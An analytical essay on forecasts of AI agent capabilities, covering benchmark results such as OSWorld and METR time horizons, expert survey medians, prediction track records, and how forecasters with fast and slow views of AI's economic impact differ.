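The State of AI forecast is the most direct test of whether agents can learn from experience. An agent has to improve "without a model upgrade" and succeed on new tasks, so neither switching to a newer model nor remembering old tasks would be enough. The target is ambitious. In the largest gain from the *ReasoningBank* experiments, an agent's notes eliminated about 14% of its failures on web tasks, well short of half. Even detailed recordings of a person doing the work eliminated only about 21% of an agent's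 failures in *OS-Marathon*.

A single agent anywhere could make the forecast come true, and the wording sets no starting failure rate, so going from 2% failures to 1% in one narrow job would count just as much as going from 60% to 30%. It is also unclear whether retraining the same model on a customer's records counts as an upgrade. A tester would need about 200 new tasks before the month of work and another 200 after it to be reasonably sure that a fall from 20% to 10% was real. Of the 69 State of AI Report predictions graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

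Patel's tax forecast requires an AI to collect receipts from different websites, work out what is missing, and email people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in about a week. OSWorld 2.0's reimbursement task is a much smaller version of this, and an agent got it wrong in the first half of 2026. Current agents do better, but in Patel's version some people won't reply for days and the owner is responsible for any mistakes, which are both hard to reproduce in a benchmark.

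The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey began, the best model could complete 80% of software tasks lasting an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, but that is only about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take less than a year even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months. These experts must either expect progress to slow sharply or distrust the trend. If computer use kept to its own apparent trend, it would reach the same level between late 2027 and early 2029, before the median expert expects it even for software.

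Some open forecasting questions are too easy or too vague to be informative. In June 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 93% chance that the creator of one question would think computer use had "significantly improved since 2025". That would be hard to deny after the year's results, but the answer still depends on one person's opinion.

### What divides the forecasters

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy soon often make similar predictions about benchmarks to those who expect it to take decades. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to give somewhat higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

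This limits how much anyone can learn from a rising OSWorld score. Suppose someone who expects rapid change had given a 45% chance of a score above 70% in 2025, and someone who expects slow change had given 30%. An observer who had found the two views equally plausible should give the faster view 60% after seeing a score above 70%. That is a modest shift from 50% for a year that looked dramatic, and another year of results that both sides expected would not produce a larger one.

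Much of the disagreement is about what the scores imply. Epoch AI illustrates this with Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the environment company Mechanize and has argued that AI will take several decades to transform the economy. Erdil can hold this view even if he expects fast progress on benchmarks, because he can think they are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs. If an agent completed 90% of OSWorld 2.0 in 2028, someone with his view could still expect most office jobs to last for many years, because jobs also involve unwritten knowledge, changing priorities and responsibility for mistakes. Lifland treats benchmark progress as a better guide, though he too has moved his forecasts later. In early 2026 he expected fully automated coding in the early 2030s.

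Patel has said that models are getting more impressive as quickly as optimists predict, but more useful only as quickly as pessimists predict. Shopping agents fit this pattern. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that within a year a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by agents, and it graded this prediction a miss. The largest figure it mentions is about $1 billion in annual transactions, claimed by the founder of a company called Instinct.

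Revenue is an exception, because forecasters underestimated it. The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Although the organizers had supplied an outdated starting figure, Epoch AI estimates that a better one would still have led to forecasts of no more than about $19 billion. Cotra was also much too pessimistic about revenue and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, which is the opposite of Patel's pattern.

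These companies also sell chatbots and coding tools, so high revenue doesn't show that people find computer-use agents useful. Sales through agents could be low even if the agents can shop, because Amazon blocks most of them regardless of how capable they are.
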